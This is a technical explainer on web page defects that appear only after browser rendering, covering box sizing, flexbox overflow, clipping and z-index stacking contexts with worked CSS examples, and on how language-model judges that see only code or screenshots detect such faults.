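# Front-end defects that become visible only after rendering in a browser

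## What a rendering-only defect is and how a browser produces the page

Developers write a web page as text in three languages. HTML holds the content and its structure, CSS holds the rules for its appearance, and JavaScript holds programs that run while the page is open. A browser turns this text into an image, a process called rendering, and visitors see only the image. Some faults are obvious in the image but hard to find in the text, such as a sentence that runs out of its box, a banner that overlaps a menu, or a stretched photograph. These faults matter more now that language models, which generate text and code, both write and grade web pages. A grader that receives only the code has to work out what the page would look like.

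A short fragment is enough to produce a fault of this kind.

```html
<style>
  body    { margin: 0; font-family: sans-serif; }
  .notice { position: fixed; top: 0; left: 0; width: 100%;
            height: 40px; background: gold; }
  h1      { margin: 16px; font-size: 40px; line-height: 48px; }
</style>
<div class="notice">Free delivery this week</div>
<h1>Garden tools</h1>
```

Every line is valid and ordinary. The notice stays at the top of the window while the visitor scrolls, and the heading has a sensible size and some space around it. But on the screen, the gold bar covers about the upper half of the words "Garden tools".

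### From source text to pixels

The browser first parses the HTML, turning a string of characters into the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of page elements. In the fragment, the tree has a `div` and an `h1` side by side. Kosaka notes in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that a browser accepts any HTML without raising an error. If an author closes a bold tag before the italic tag inside it, the browser silently rearranges the two into a legal tree, which may differ from the one the author intended.

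The browser next works out the style of each element. A CSS file is a list of rules, each with a selector, which is a pattern that picks out elements, followed by declarations, each of which gives a value to one property. For example, the selector `h1` matches every top-level heading, the selector `.notice` matches every element of the class "notice", and `height: 40px` is a declaration. When two rules give different values to the same property of the same element, the browser applies an order of precedence called the cascade, in which a more specific selector generally overrides a less specific one. The result is the element's computed style, which has one value for every CSS property, including the many that the page's own CSS never sets. Some of those values come from a style sheet that ships with the browser. Panchekha, Geller and colleagues (2018) explain in *Verifying That Web Pages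 Have Accessible Layout* that text inside a `b` tag is bold because of that sheet, not because of anything intrinsic to the tag.

After computing styles, the browser performs layout, which gives each visible element a rectangular box with coordinates and a size. In the CSS box model, the content sits in the middle, padding separates it from the border, and the margin is empty space outside the border. A box usually takes its width from the box that contains it, starting from the viewport, the area of the browser window in which the page appears. Its height usually grows to fit its contents. For text, the box's width, the font and the font size determine how many words fit on a line. The number of lines determines the paragraph's height, which determines where the next paragraph starts.

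The boxes do not match the DOM one for one. An element with `display: none` gets no box, while one with `visibility: hidden` keeps its box and leaves a gap. CSS can also add text that is not in the DOM.

In the fragment, `position: fixed` pins the bar to the viewport and takes it out of the normal flow. The bar occupies the top 40 pixels of the viewport but reserves no space, so the heading starts where it would without the bar, 16 pixels down because of its margin. The heading's first line ends at 64 pixels, so the two overlap from 16 to 40 pixels.

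When boxes overlap, the drawing order determines which one appears on top. In the paint step, the browser writes a list of drawing instructions, whose order need not follow the HTML. It paints a box with a fixed position after the ordinary ones, so the bar covers the heading even though the bar comes first in the source. The browser then divides the page into layers, turns each layer into pixels and combines the layers into one picture (compositing). Scrolling mostly reuses the finished layers and does not uncover the heading, which only moves further up beneath the bar.

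Kosaka notes that when the parser reaches a script, it normally has to stop and wait, because the script may change the document. Scripts can also run later, adding elements or rewriting styles, and the browser then repeats whichever rendering steps the change affects. A shop page, for example, may fetch its products and prices after the HTML has loaded, so the DOM can contain a lot that isn't in any HTML file.

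The fault comes from how several lines of the fragment interact. To find it, a reader has to combine a height from one rule with a margin from another and remember that a fixed-position element reserves no space in the layout.

### What counts as a defect, and what does not

A rendering-only defect is a fault that a user can see on the displayed page but that is not apparent from the source code. A fault is apparent if a competent developer would recognise it by reading the code, without working out positions, sizes or which style rule takes precedence. White text on a white background is a rendering-only defect if the two colours come from rules in different files, but not if a single rule sets both, because a developer would notice the fault when reading that rule.

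A change that the designer intended, such as folding three columns into one on a phone, is not a fault. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of pages written by AI tools, therefore counts only a "user-perceivable visual failure" that does not come from intended adaptation and that harms the page's presentation, its usability or access to its content. *Fault Localization in Web Applications via Model Finding* (Hallé and Beroual, 2016) uses a broader definition. Its "layout-based bug" is any defect with visible effects on page content, but "content" includes the structure and style attributes of elements, which a program can read and a visitor may never notice. The narrower definition is better for a question about what users see.

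Syntax errors differ from rendering-only defects because they break the grammar of a language, so a linter, a program that checks source text against rules, can find them without rendering the page. A syntax error can still affect the page. For example, a browser skips a misspelt CSS property, and the style goes missing. Rendering-only defects often occur in grammatically correct code, and they cause no crash or exception, which Panchekha and colleagues think makes developers more likely to overlook them.

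A functional bug concerns what the page does, so a "Buy" button that adds nothing to the basket can still look normal. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web programming by language models, separates functional defects from visual ones. It uses injected defects, which researchers deliberately put into clean pages so that the type and location of each are known. Seven of its eleven types are visual: covered elements, crowding, overlapping text, misalignment, poor contrast, overflow and distorted proportions. The others are loss of interactivity and three kinds of markup error. The two categories are not perfectly distinct, since an invisible layer on top of the "Buy" button stops it from working and is therefore a functional bug with a layout cause.

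Matters of taste, such as a dull colour scheme or a layout that one reviewer finds old-fashioned, are not rendering-only defects, but they are harder to exclude. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared 100 pairs of pages and chose the better page in each pair or declared a tie. They gave the same answer 65% of the time. On a set of 50 pairs with a written list of yes-or-no checks for each, agreement rose to 92%. The two annotators in Guo and colleagues' study followed a fixed procedure, checking among other things whether an element was missing, ran out of the viewport or overlapped another. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The studies used different measures on different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank them. They do suggest that people can agree fairly well about faults once they have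 settled what to look for.

There are also differences that only an instrument would pick up. *vWitness* (2020), which presents a system for checking web pages by computer vision, shows that the same text varies slightly between browsers in height, width, brightness and letter spacing. Hallé and Beroual found an element on LinkedIn misaligned by a single pixel. *Automatic Visual Verification of Layout Failures in Responsively Designed Web Pages* (Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2019) describes a real page whose layout is sound in a viewport 966 pixels wide. At 934 pixels two boxes overlap, but a visitor would see nothing wrong. At 933 pixels an oval drops to the next line and partly covers the content above it. Of these examples, only the 933-pixel case is a rendering-only defect.

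Althomali and colleagues built a tool, Viser, to sort visible collisions from invisible ones. It changes the opacity of the elements involved and checks whether the pixels change. Viser classified 117 reports that people had already sorted by hand, and its results differed from theirs on 28, so deciding what counts as visible takes some judgement in borderline cases.

### Deducible and underdetermined defects

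A defect can be "not apparent" in two ways. The half-covered heading is a deducible defect, because everything that causes it is in the source and a perfect reader could work it out. An underdetermined defect depends on something the source does not fix, such as the width of the window, the fonts on the visitor's computer, the dimensions of an image or live data.

Guo and colleagues write R(p, e) for the rendering of page p in environment e, where the result is a screenshot together with the DOM after rendering. The source, p, is enough to identify a deducible defect, because R(p, e) is faulty in any ordinary environment, whereas an underdetermined defect makes R(p, e) faulty for some values of e and sound for others. Their study uses static pages, which excludes live data; for most commercial sites, e would have to include that data.

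A machine with enough time can deduce layout defects from a page's source. VizAssert, built by Panchekha and colleagues, takes a page's HTML and CSS and a requirement such as "text does not overlap". It translates both into arithmetic constraints on the edges of boxes, then uses a solver to search for a window size and a font size that would violate the requirement. If the solver proves that none exists, the page meets the requirement for every viewport width from 1,024 to 1,920 pixels, every height from 800 to 1,080 and every default font size from 16 to 32. On 62 professionally designed pages, the tool found 64 violations and raised 13 false alarms. In one violation, second-level headings in a sidebar were 14 pixels and the third-level links below them were 16, so the less important text looked more important.

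Of 100 pages, only those 62 stayed within the part of CSS that VizAssert supports. The tool does not analyse JavaScript or server-generated content, and 11 of its 502 checks timed out after thirty minutes.

VizAssert also raises the first awkward case, a fault that appears at only one window width. The defect is underdetermined because the source does not fix the width, yet the tool can name a width at which the page fails. It may be possible to deduce from the source that a card breaks in a window 933 pixels wide, but not that a particular visitor sees it broken. If a test specifies that every page will be shown at 1,280 by 800 pixels, a fault that depends only on the window's size becomes deducible for that test. Whether a defect is deducible or underdetermined therefore depends on both the source and what else the reader knows.

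A fault that appears only with a long user name is harder to find from the source. A profile card has room for "Ana Ruiz" but not for a name of forty letters, and the source contains only a slot, which is filled from a database when the page opens. Translation produces a similar problem. Hallé and Beroual describe a page whose designers had positioned its elements to suit English text, so the elements overlapped when the text was in French, which was longer. A reader can deduce the overlap from the project's files if they include the French labels, but not if another service sends the labels when the page loads. Changing a single word can be enough to cause an overlap. One of VizAssert's false alarms concerned the word "SALE", whose box overlapped the box of a date. The letters did not touch the date because none of them reaches below the line. Panchekha and colleagues observe that the text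 would have overlapped if the word had been "Liquidation".

A defect may appear in only one browser because, as Guo and colleagues point out, browsers differ in their layout calculations, spacing rules and handling of overflow. If a browser departs from the CSS standard, part of the cause lies in the browser's own code. Someone reading the page's code therefore can't identify the defect without knowing which browser the visitor has and how that browser misbehaves. Such defects are uncommon in practice. In that study, 1.0% of the AI-written pages had failures only between browsers, compared with 67.5% that had failures only between devices.

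Someone who misses a deducible defect when reading the source could, in principle, have found it by reasoning better. If the defect is underdetermined by the source, the reader can at most warn of a possible problem, such as a long name that may not fit. Such warnings take little effort, and a reader could avoid missing any defect by warning about everything.

Arabic and Hebrew pages need a mirrored layout, and Bootstrap, a popular library of ready-made styles, ships one style sheet for left-to-right pages and a mirrored one for right-to-left pages. In *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects*, Yadav (2026) ran both sheets through a linter that flags any property with a physical "left" or "right" in it. The linter gave 1,744 warnings for each, although only the mirrored sheet is correct for an Arabic page. It enforced a convention as intended, but its output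 cannot be used to tell a broken page from a sound one. For the same reason, a judge's miss rate, the share of visible defects it fails to report, means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of clean pages on which it reports a defect.

### Judges and the evidence they receive

A language-model judge is a language model that receives a page in some form, with grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Li and colleagues use the two common formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two pages or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one page at a time. Researchers often report an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the human one. This rate doesn't measure how well the judge detects defects, because a judge can choose the better of two pages without noticing a fault in either.

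In *LiveEvalBench*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) sort earlier benchmarks by whether the evaluator inspects source code, behaviour in a running page or the rendered image, and they divide their own evaluation along similar lines. Their "Code Engineer" has the source files and a terminal, while their "UI Tester" works only through the browser, without access to the code. For visible defects, the useful division is between source code, screenshots and measurements from the browser.

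A source-only judge gets the code without a screenshot or measurements, so it has to infer the result of each step the browser would perform. Some metrics use only code even when they concern appearance. *WebCoderBench* (2026) lists the consistency of component styles, one of its 24 metrics, under visual quality, but assesses it from code without rendering.

A screenshot judge gets an image of the rendered page, with or without the code. Li and colleagues give judges that accept images both the code and a picture of the page as it first appears. An image settles many questions that the code leaves open, because it shows the page at a definite window width with definite data in every slot, but it settles them only for that environment. A desktop browser screenshot gives no direct evidence about the page on a phone, and a picture of the opening state doesn't include a menu the visitor hasn't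 opened yet.

A program can measure a page by querying the browser for computed styles and box coordinates. A language model can receive the results as text, or ordinary code can check them against fixed rules. The auditor in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) uses fixed rules to check for accessibility faults, and shrinks the viewport to 320 pixels to see whether the page adapts. It found all 57 injected defects in a set of 42 pages and flagged none of the 12 clean ones, though its developers had written both the faults and the checks. The checkers in *AesCode* (2026), a system for training models to write attractive pages, read both the DOM and the screenshot, and one of them calculates how much of each overflowing element remains inside the canvas.

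Measurements are exact, but they do not include the author's intention. For example, an Arabic paragraph may have a border on its left side because the author wrote "left" by mistake, or because the author correctly asked for a border at the end of the line, which in Arabic is the left. The browser reports the same computed style in both cases. Yadav ran a detector that relies on a single rendering on four correct borders of this kind, and it flagged all four.

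## Overflow and clipping

Overflow is content that extends past the edge of its box, such as the end of a long word, the last line of a paragraph in a box that is too short, or part of a table wider than the phone's screen. According to the CSS Working Group's draft specification *CSS Overflow Module Level 3*, overflow in the first version of CSS was generally an author's mistake, and the extra content was likely to overlap its neighbours. CSS Level 2 let authors scroll or hide the extra content instead, so overflow is not necessarily a fault. To recognise a fault, a reader needs to know the size of the box, the size of its contents and roughly what the author wanted.

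### How a box gets its size

An ordinary block with no explicit width fits its container because its content gets the container's width minus the block's own margin, border and padding. An explicit width is riskier because, by default, CSS applies it to the content alone and adds the padding and border outside. The W3C specification of box sizing gives the example of a box with a width of 100 pixels and, on its left side, 10 pixels of padding and a 10-pixel border, which takes up 120 pixels. Under `box-sizing: border-box`, the same declarations produce a box of 100 pixels with 80 left for the content. Many style sheets set `border-box` for every element in one rule near the top, so a reader who looks only at the box's own rule can't tell which calculation applies.

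The difference is often enough to cause overflow. In a 375-pixel window, a block with `width: 100%` and 16 pixels of padding on each side is 407 pixels wide under the default and 375 under `border-box`. In a W3C example, a container 38 em wide (an em is the font size) holds two columns, each with `width: 50%` and a 1 em border. The columns fit side by side under `border-box`, but under the default each would be 21 em wide and the second would drop below the first.

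Developers can also set minimum and maximum sizes, and when these conflict the browser uses the minimum. A developer might write `max-width: 100%` to keep a box inside a phone screen, but if another rule gives that box `min-width: 400px`, it will be 400 pixels wide in a 375-pixel window.

The browser also measures the contents. A paragraph's min-content width is the width it needs if the text breaks at every permitted point, usually the width of its longest word. Its max-content width is the width it needs with no line breaks. W3C illustrates the two with the text "abc def ehg" in a box that may take any width between them. In a container 9 characters wide, the box fills the container and the text wraps. In one 16 characters wide, the box is only as wide as the text. In one 2 characters wide, the three-letter words can't break, so the box keeps its min-content width and overflows the container.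 Email addresses, file names and product codes often cause the same problem in much wider containers.

A box normally grows to fit its contents, so text runs out of the bottom only if the developer has limited the height. A box with `height: 40px` has room for two 20-pixel lines of text. If a narrower window or a larger font pushes the text onto a third line, that line hangs below the box. The browser still positions the next element from the bottom of the 40-pixel box, so the two texts overlap. *Nighthawk* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of display faults in Android apps, gives badly set heights and enlarged fonts as the main reasons one component covers part of another.

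### An email address in a 375-pixel window

Flexible box layout, or flexbox, places elements in a row or column and divides the available space among them. This contact card uses it to put a round picture beside a name and an address.

```html
<style>
  body    { margin: 0; font: 15px Arial, sans-serif; }
  .card   { display: flex; gap: 12px; padding: 16px; }
  .avatar { flex: none; width: 48px; height: 48px;
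            border-radius: 50%; background: teal; }
  .who    { flex: 1; }
</style>
<div class="card">
  <div class="avatar"></div>
  <div class="who">
    <strong>Customer support</strong>
    <div class="mail">bartholomew.featherstonehaugh@example.com</div>
  </div>
</div>
```

In a window 375 pixels wide, 16 pixels of padding on each side leave 343 for the row. The avatar and the gap take 60, which leaves 283 for the text. The address needs about 320 pixels in this font and has no point where a line can break, so the row overflows by about 37 pixels. The first 16 cross the card's right padding, and the other 21 extend past the edge of the window, so the page scrolls sideways.

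The cause is a flex item's automatic minimum width, a default that does not appear in the code. For an item with visible overflow, this minimum is based on its min-content width. The CSS Working Group explains in its flexbox specification that flex items "won't shrink below their minimum content size" unless the developer changes the minimum. In CSS Level 2, the initial minimum was zero. When Firefox adopted the new rule, dholbert, a user of Mozilla's bug tracker, opened a report to collect the pages that it broke. Developers can easily overlook the rule even when they consult the standard. In a public discussion of the specification, zjopy (2020) called the sentence about shrinking a "small comment hidden" at the end of a subsection.

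The faulty code also looks correct because `flex: 1` appears to mean "take the remaining space", which would be 283 pixels. No length in the style sheet exceeds 48 pixels, and the address looks like ordinary text that would wrap. The row fits in any window at least 412 pixels wide, so a developer who checks the page only on a desktop screen sees nothing wrong.

One added declaration repairs it:

```css
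.who { flex: 1; overflow-wrap: anywhere; }
```

The browser may now break the address at any point if it doesn't fit, and it includes those break points when it calculates the min-content width, so the column shrinks to 283 pixels and the address continues on a second line. A more familiar repair is `min-width: 0`, which dholbert hoped would be enough for most of the broken pages. Here it also shrinks the column to 283 pixels, but the text still sticks out by 37 pixels and the page looks the same as before.

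The same default can stretch a whole page. If the main column of an article is a flex item and contains a 900-pixel-wide table, the column becomes at least 900 pixels wide, and every paragraph in it may become that wide too. The Working Group warns about this case and recommends an explicit minimum width, such as `min-width: 12em`, for major content areas.

A row of several items can also overflow because a flex container keeps all its items on one line by default, unless the stylesheet sets `flex-wrap: wrap`. In one of the specification's examples, four 80-pixel items share a 300-pixel container that wraps, so three fit on the first line and the fourth moves to the next. Without wrapping, the browser would try to shrink each item to 75 pixels. If their contents or a fixed minimum width prevented that, the row would overflow by 20 pixels. Guo and colleagues found AI-written pages that used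 flexbox and other responsive features but omitted wrapping and set fixed widths that suited a desktop screen but not a phone.

### Visible, clipped, scrolled and shortened

The `overflow` property determines what a browser does with content that doesn't fit. Suppose the developer has added only `min-width: 0` to `.who`, so the box around the address is 283 pixels wide but the text still needs 320. The result depends on the declarations for `.mail`.

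| Declarations for `.mail` | What the visitor sees | How the visitor can reach the rest |
|---|---|---|
| `overflow: visible` (the default) | The address runs past its box and past the window | By scrolling the page sideways |
| `overflow: hidden` | The address stops at the edge of the box, possibly in mid-letter | Not by hand, though a script can still scroll the box |
| `overflow: clip` | The same picture | Not at all, because even scripts can't scroll the box |
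| `overflow: auto` | The address stops at the edge, usually with a scrollbar | By scrolling inside the box |
| `overflow: hidden; text-overflow: ellipsis` | The address ends in "…" | Not by hand |

An ellipsis at least shows the visitor that something is missing. But developers can set `text-overflow` on the wrong element, because it acts only on that element's own text and child elements don't inherit it. Setting it on `.who` would do nothing for the address, which has its own `div`. The Working Group's examples include a similar case, in which a nested paragraph runs into the edge without an ellipsis.

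Developers often remove sideways scrolling by setting `overflow-x: hidden` on the `body` element. If the root `html` element has no overflow setting of its own, the browser applies the body's value to the viewport, which stops sideways scrolling on the whole page. The address in the original card is still too wide, however, and visitors can no longer scroll to its last 21 pixels. That is roughly the width of the letters "om", so a visitor who wants to write to customer support sees an address that ends in "example.c". Visitors might not notice the missing letters, although anyone would have noticed the scrolling.

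If an element inside the page has its overflow set to `hidden` in one direction, the browser changes a `visible` setting in the other direction to `auto`. A developer who uses `overflow-x: hidden` to trim a card's sides may therefore also cut off a label meant to stick out of its top, or give the card a vertical scrollbar.

Some content can be unreachable even without `overflow: hidden`. Scrolling starts at one corner of the page, normally the top left for English text, and visitors can't scroll past it. They can therefore scroll to content that extends beyond the right edge, but not to content that extends beyond the left. For example, a row of five 90-pixel tabs that can't shrink, centred in a 375-pixel window, extends 37.5 pixels beyond each edge. Visitors can scroll to the end of the last tab, but the first 37.5 pixels of the first tab stay out of view.

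### Positioned elements and scrollbars

An absolutely positioned element (`position: absolute`) reserves no space, so its container does not grow to hold it. If a card contains one line of text 24 pixels high and an absolutely positioned photograph 200 pixels high that starts at the top, the card is 24 pixels high. The photograph extends 176 pixels below the card and covers whatever comes next. This overlap isn't apparent from the structure of the code, where the photograph is inside the card.

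Clipping is less predictable for absolutely positioned elements because it can depend on a declaration that may look unrelated to it. A box clips an absolutely positioned descendant only if the descendant takes its position from that box or from an element between them. For example, if a card has `overflow: hidden` and `position: relative`, a drop-down menu inside it takes its position from the card, and the browser cuts the menu off at the card's edge. If the menu instead takes its position from an element outside the card, it can open in full.

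Scrollbars cause another kind of overflow. An element with `width: 100vw` can be wider than the page, because `vw` is one hundredth of the viewport's width and browsers have traditionally counted the vertical scrollbar as part of that width. Overlay scrollbars float above the page and take no space, but classic ones occupy a strip of their own. In a window 1,280 pixels wide with a 15-pixel classic scrollbar, the page has 1,265 pixels while 100vw is traditionally 1,280, so the element is 15 pixels too wide and a horizontal scrollbar appears. The vertical scrollbar normally appears only when the page is taller than the window, so a shop page could display correctly with three products and overflow with thirty.

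CSS-Tricks advises developers on Macs to set the system to always show scrollbars, because otherwise they may never see the layout shifts that visitors with permanent scrollbars do.

Browser makers have partly addressed the problem. A bug report for WebKit, Safari's engine, describes a viewport 200 pixels wide with 20-pixel scrollbars. The reporter argues that 100vw should be 200 pixels if scrollbars appear only when needed, but 180 if the page always shows them, and complains that browsers ignored the second case. The CSS Working Group's minutes of 29 November 2023 record a decision to subtract the scrollbar's width from 100vw when the root element has `overflow: scroll`. According to Bram.us (2026), in *Using 100vw is now scrollbar-aware (in Chrome 145+, under the right conditions)*, Chrome has done this since version 145, and also does it when the page reserves space for the scrollbar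 with `scrollbar-gutter: stable`. Modern CSS's *Scrollbar-Aware 100vw with scrollbar-gutter* warns that some of the most widely used browsers lack the feature. The same CSS can therefore fit in one browser and overflow in another, and it can still overflow in Chrome on an ordinary page that neither forces nor reserves a scrollbar.

### Types of responsive layout failure

A responsive page changes its layout with the width of the window. Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn, who developed the layout checker ReDeCheck, divide the failures of such pages into five types, most of which involve overflow.

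- Element collision: two elements that should be apart run into each other as the window narrows. A 160-pixel logo pinned to the left of a header and a 240-pixel menu pinned to the right overlap in any window narrower than 400 pixels.
- Element protrusion: an element sticks out of its container. The contact card would do this in a 375-pixel sidebar on a desktop page, where there is still plenty of window to the right.
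- Viewport protrusion: an element extends beyond the window, as the email address does on the phone.
- Wrapping: an element drops to a new line because its row has run out of space. W3C's two columns would do so without `border-box`.
- Small-range failure: the layout breaks only within a narrow range of widths, often because two rules meet badly. If one rule shows the phone menu up to 768 pixels and another shows the desktop menu from 768 pixels, both menus appear at exactly 768.

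These types describe geometry, so one cause can produce several of them. A row that can't shrink may protrude from its container in one design and collide with a neighbour in another. Guo and colleagues started with categories from ReDeCheck and an older tool, but combined protrusion from a container, protrusion from the window and clipped content into one class called overflow, which they found in 23.1% of the faulty renderings. One study's count of "overflow" may therefore include cases that another study lists under two or three headings.

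### Which causes a reader can deduce

A reader who knows the window's width and the defaults can work out several of the defects above with arithmetic, although the relevant numbers may be in different files. These include the 407-pixel block, the minimum that overrides the maximum, the photograph that overflows its card and the two menus at 768 pixels.

Some deducible defects are caused by a missing line of code. A `meta` tag tells phone browsers to lay out the page at the width of the device. Guo and colleagues explain that without it the browser uses a desktop width and then shrinks the result to fit the screen. The email address would then fit in its row, but all the text would be too small to read comfortably. Someone reading the code has to notice that the tag is absent and redo every calculation that assumed a width of 375 pixels.

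The email address itself is a borderline case. The source gives the text and font size and specifies Arial, but the visitor's computer may not have Arial. Calculating the exact overflow requires the letter widths in the font the browser uses. The address has 41 characters, so it fits into 283 pixels only if they average no more than about 6.9 pixels each, and in Arial at this size they average about 7.8. A reader who knows that average could predict the overflow with some confidence, but could not be sure that it would be 37 pixels. If the source contained only a placeholder for the address, the defect would be underdetermined, like the long user name on the profile card.

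The CSS alone doesn't determine whether an element set to 100vw overflows. The overflow also depends on the visitor's operating system, browser and settings. On a shop's product page, it sometimes depends on how many products are in stock, because a longer list can add a vertical scrollbar, and 100vw includes the scrollbar's width.

Liu and colleagues tried to detect display faults in Android apps without analyzing the screenshots themselves. For 50 faulty and 50 sound screenshots, they applied simple rules to the layout files, such as flagging components whose coordinates intersect. About a third of the reports were correct (precision 0.32), and the rules found about a third of the faults (recall 0.36). In one case, the text in an input field was cut off, but no rule could detect this because the file did not give the font size. Toolbars and dialogs that float above other components on purpose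 produced false alarms. The rules were crude and the files were not web pages, so these results are weak evidence about what a language model can infer from HTML and CSS, but missing layout information and intentional overlap are also obstacles on the web.

### Deliberate clipping

Clipping in a carousel is not a defect, because the author intends to show one slide at a time and hide the others. In a 343-pixel box, three slides of the same width form a strip 1,029 pixels long, of which the browser hides 686, so the overflow is much larger than the email address's. The Working Group names the intention to hide content as the case in which clipping makes sense.

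In practice, clipping is a defect if visitors can't reach the hidden content or if it cuts off something they are supposed to read now. A script can still scroll a carousel that has `overflow: hidden`, so arrow buttons can bring up the other slides. If the buttons are missing or their script fails, the same CSS leaves those slides out of reach, which is a defect. A half-visible slide at the edge may be a deliberate hint that there is more to see, but a price cut in half at the edge of a table that can't scroll is a defect.

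Shortened titles need a similar judgement. An ellipsis after "Garden hose" is harmless if the shop sells only one garden hose, but if it sells a 15-metre and a 25-metre hose and both titles are cut to "Garden hose…", visitors can't tell them apart. The ellipsis is in the source, but whether it causes this defect depends on the catalogue.

A screenshot may be worse evidence than the code for telling deliberate clipping from an accident. A reader can't scroll a screenshot, and a working carousel can look identical to a broken one. The source may contain the arrow buttons, the script that moves the slides and a class name such as "carousel", all of which help the reader decide.

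## Stacking errors and covered elements

Overflowing text, a narrow window or a fixed bar can make two elements overlap on the screen. The browser then paints one over the other, so the visitor can't see what is underneath. Developers can influence the order with the `z-index` property. Elements with a higher `z-index` generally appear on top, but an element set to 9999 can still end up beneath one set to 10.

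### Painting order

The order comes from W3C's *Appendix E. Elaborate description of Stacking Contexts*, part of the CSS 2.2 specification. The browser starts with whatever is farthest from the visitor and paints each later item over the earlier ones. Leaving out tables, outlines and some special cases, it paints an element and its contents in this order:

1. the element's own background and border
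2. positioned descendants with a negative `z-index`, lowest first
3. the backgrounds and borders of ordinary blocks
4. floats, such as a picture with text flowing around it
5. ordinary text and images
6. positioned descendants with a `z-index` of `auto` (the default) or 0, in source order
7. positioned descendants with a positive `z-index`, lowest first

W3C's *CSS Positioned Layout Module Level 3* (2021) defines an element as positioned if its `position` property has any value other than the default, `static`.

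The painting order can surprise a developer even on a page with no `z-index`. Suppose a price box has a white background and a negative margin that pulls it up over the last line of the paragraph before it. The browser paints the backgrounds of all ordinary blocks before any of their text, so the line and the price appear on top of each other, even though the box comes later in the source. If the box also has `position: relative`, the browser paints all of it in step 6, after the text, and the box hides the line. That declaration doesn't move the box by itself, and developers often add it for unrelated reasons.

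### Stacking contexts

The browser applies the painting order separately inside each stacking context, a group of elements that it paints together and then places in the page as one unit. The root element forms the outermost context, and contexts can be nested. The browser compares `z-index` values only within the same context.

*Stacking context*, an article on the web developer reference site MDN, compares nested `z-index` values to version numbers. An element with a `z-index` of 6 inside a parent with a `z-index` of 4 is at 4-6, so it lies beneath the parent's neighbour, which has a `z-index` of 5. In web.dev's *Z-index and stacking contexts*, a child has a `z-index` of 999, but its parent has 1 and the neighbouring parent has 2, so the second parent covers the child where they overlap.

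In CSS 2, only `z-index` created a stacking context, and it applied only to positioned elements (Sapin, 2019, *Paint order of non-positioned stacking context*). Later parts of CSS added many other ways to create one, and Brufau (2020) warned editors of the standard that more could still appear. The table combines the main entries from MDN's list with those from a tutorial by Comeau.

| Declaration that creates a stacking context | Usual reason for writing it |
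|---|---|
| `position: relative` or `absolute`, with a `z-index` other than `auto` | To set the stacking order |
| `z-index` other than `auto` on an item in a flex or grid container | To set the stacking order |
| `position: fixed` or `sticky`, with or without a `z-index` | To keep a header or button in view |
| `opacity` below 1 | To fade an element |
| `transform`, `filter`, `perspective` or `clip-path` | To move, blur, tilt or cut out an element |
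| `mix-blend-mode` other than `normal` | To blend colours with the background |
| `will-change: transform` or `will-change: opacity` | To prepare the browser for an animation |
| `contain: layout` or `contain: paint` | To speed up rendering |
| `isolation: isolate` | To create a stacking context |

Developers write most of these declarations without stacking in mind. In *What No One Told You About Z-Index*, Walton wrote that opacity's effect on stacking was "almost never mentioned" outside the specifications.

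### A dialog behind a header

This page has a fixed header 60 pixels high and a dialog that starts 20 pixels from the top of the window. The rules are in three files.

```html
<style>
  /* layout.css */
  .header { position: fixed; top: 0; left: 0; width: 100%;
            height: 60px; z-index: 10; background: navy; }

  /* effects.css */
  main    { opacity: 0.99; }

  /* dialog.css */
  .dialog { position: fixed; top: 20px; left: 20px; width: 300px;
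            z-index: 9999; background: white; }
  .dialog h2 { margin: 0; line-height: 40px; }
</style>
<div class="header"></div>
<main>
  <div class="dialog">
    <h2>Delete this order?</h2>
    <button>Yes</button> <button>No</button>
  </div>
</main>
```

The header covers the top 40 pixels of the dialog, hiding its title. The title contains the question that the visitor has to answer with the "Yes" and "No" buttons, which are still visible.

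To predict this, a reader has to start at the root and work out which stacking context each element belongs to. The header is in the root's context and is positioned with a `z-index` of 10, so the browser paints it in step 7. The `main` element is in the same context but isn't positioned. Its opacity is below 1, so it forms its own stacking context, and the browser paints it in step 6, at level 0. The dialog belongs to that inner context, where its `z-index` of 9999 puts it above everything else in `main`. The browser paints all of `main`, including the dialog, and then paints the header over it. In MDN's notation, the dialog is at 0-9999 and the header at 10-0.

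W3C explains in its CSS colour specification why browsers treat opacity this way. To fade an element, the browser draws the element and its contents as a single image and then makes that image partly transparent, so it can't draw a header between two parts of the image. Sapin filed a bug report because the next version of the specification no longer seemed to include the sentence that puts such an element at level 0.

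If `main` had no opacity setting, the dialog and the header would both belong to the root stacking context, and the dialog would be on top. An opacity of 0.99 changes a colour by at most 3 of its 255 levels, so nobody is likely to notice it. A fade-in animation can cause the same fault even if the element ends up fully opaque. According to MDN, an element still forms a stacking context after its opacity has been animated if the animation keeps its final state (`animation-fill-mode: forwards`).

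Raising the dialog's `z-index` further can't help. Setting `z-index` to 20 on `main` has no effect either, because `main` isn't positioned. It would take effect if `body` had `display: flex`, since `z-index` also applies to flex items. The dialog would then appear above the header, but so would the rest of `main`, and its text would slide over the header as the visitor scrolled. Deleting the opacity setting fixes the page, as does moving the dialog out of `main` to the end of the document.

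### The top layer

Browsers also have a top layer, a list of elements that they paint after the rest of the document. The elements that can join it are popovers, modal dialogs and elements in full-screen mode, according to Chrome for Developers' *Top layer support in Chrome DevTools*. Under W3C's *CSS Positioned Layout Module Level 4*, a draft, an element in the top layer gets a box as though it were a sibling of the root element. Its ancestors' stacking contexts therefore don't contain it, and nothing in the document can clip it. Only elements that join the top layer later can cover it, and `z-index` doesn't change that order, as Chrome for Developers' *Meet the top layer* explains.

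If the dialog in the example were a `<dialog>` element and a script opened it with `showModal()`, it would appear above the header despite the opacity setting. But MDN's *&lt;dialog&gt;* warns that a dialog opened with the `open` attribute is non-modal, and Frain notes in *New Web APIs* that one opened with `show()` stays below the top layer. In either case, the header would cover the title again. A reader who sees `<dialog>` in the HTML therefore has to find the JavaScript that opens it.

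### Headings under a sticky header

Some elements are covered even when every `z-index` is correct. A header with `position: sticky` moves with the page until it reaches the top of the window and then stays there. When a visitor follows a link to a heading further down, such as `#prices`, the browser normally scrolls until that heading is at the top of the window. If the header is 60 pixels high and the heading 32, the header hides the heading completely, and the visitor seems to have landed in the middle of a section.

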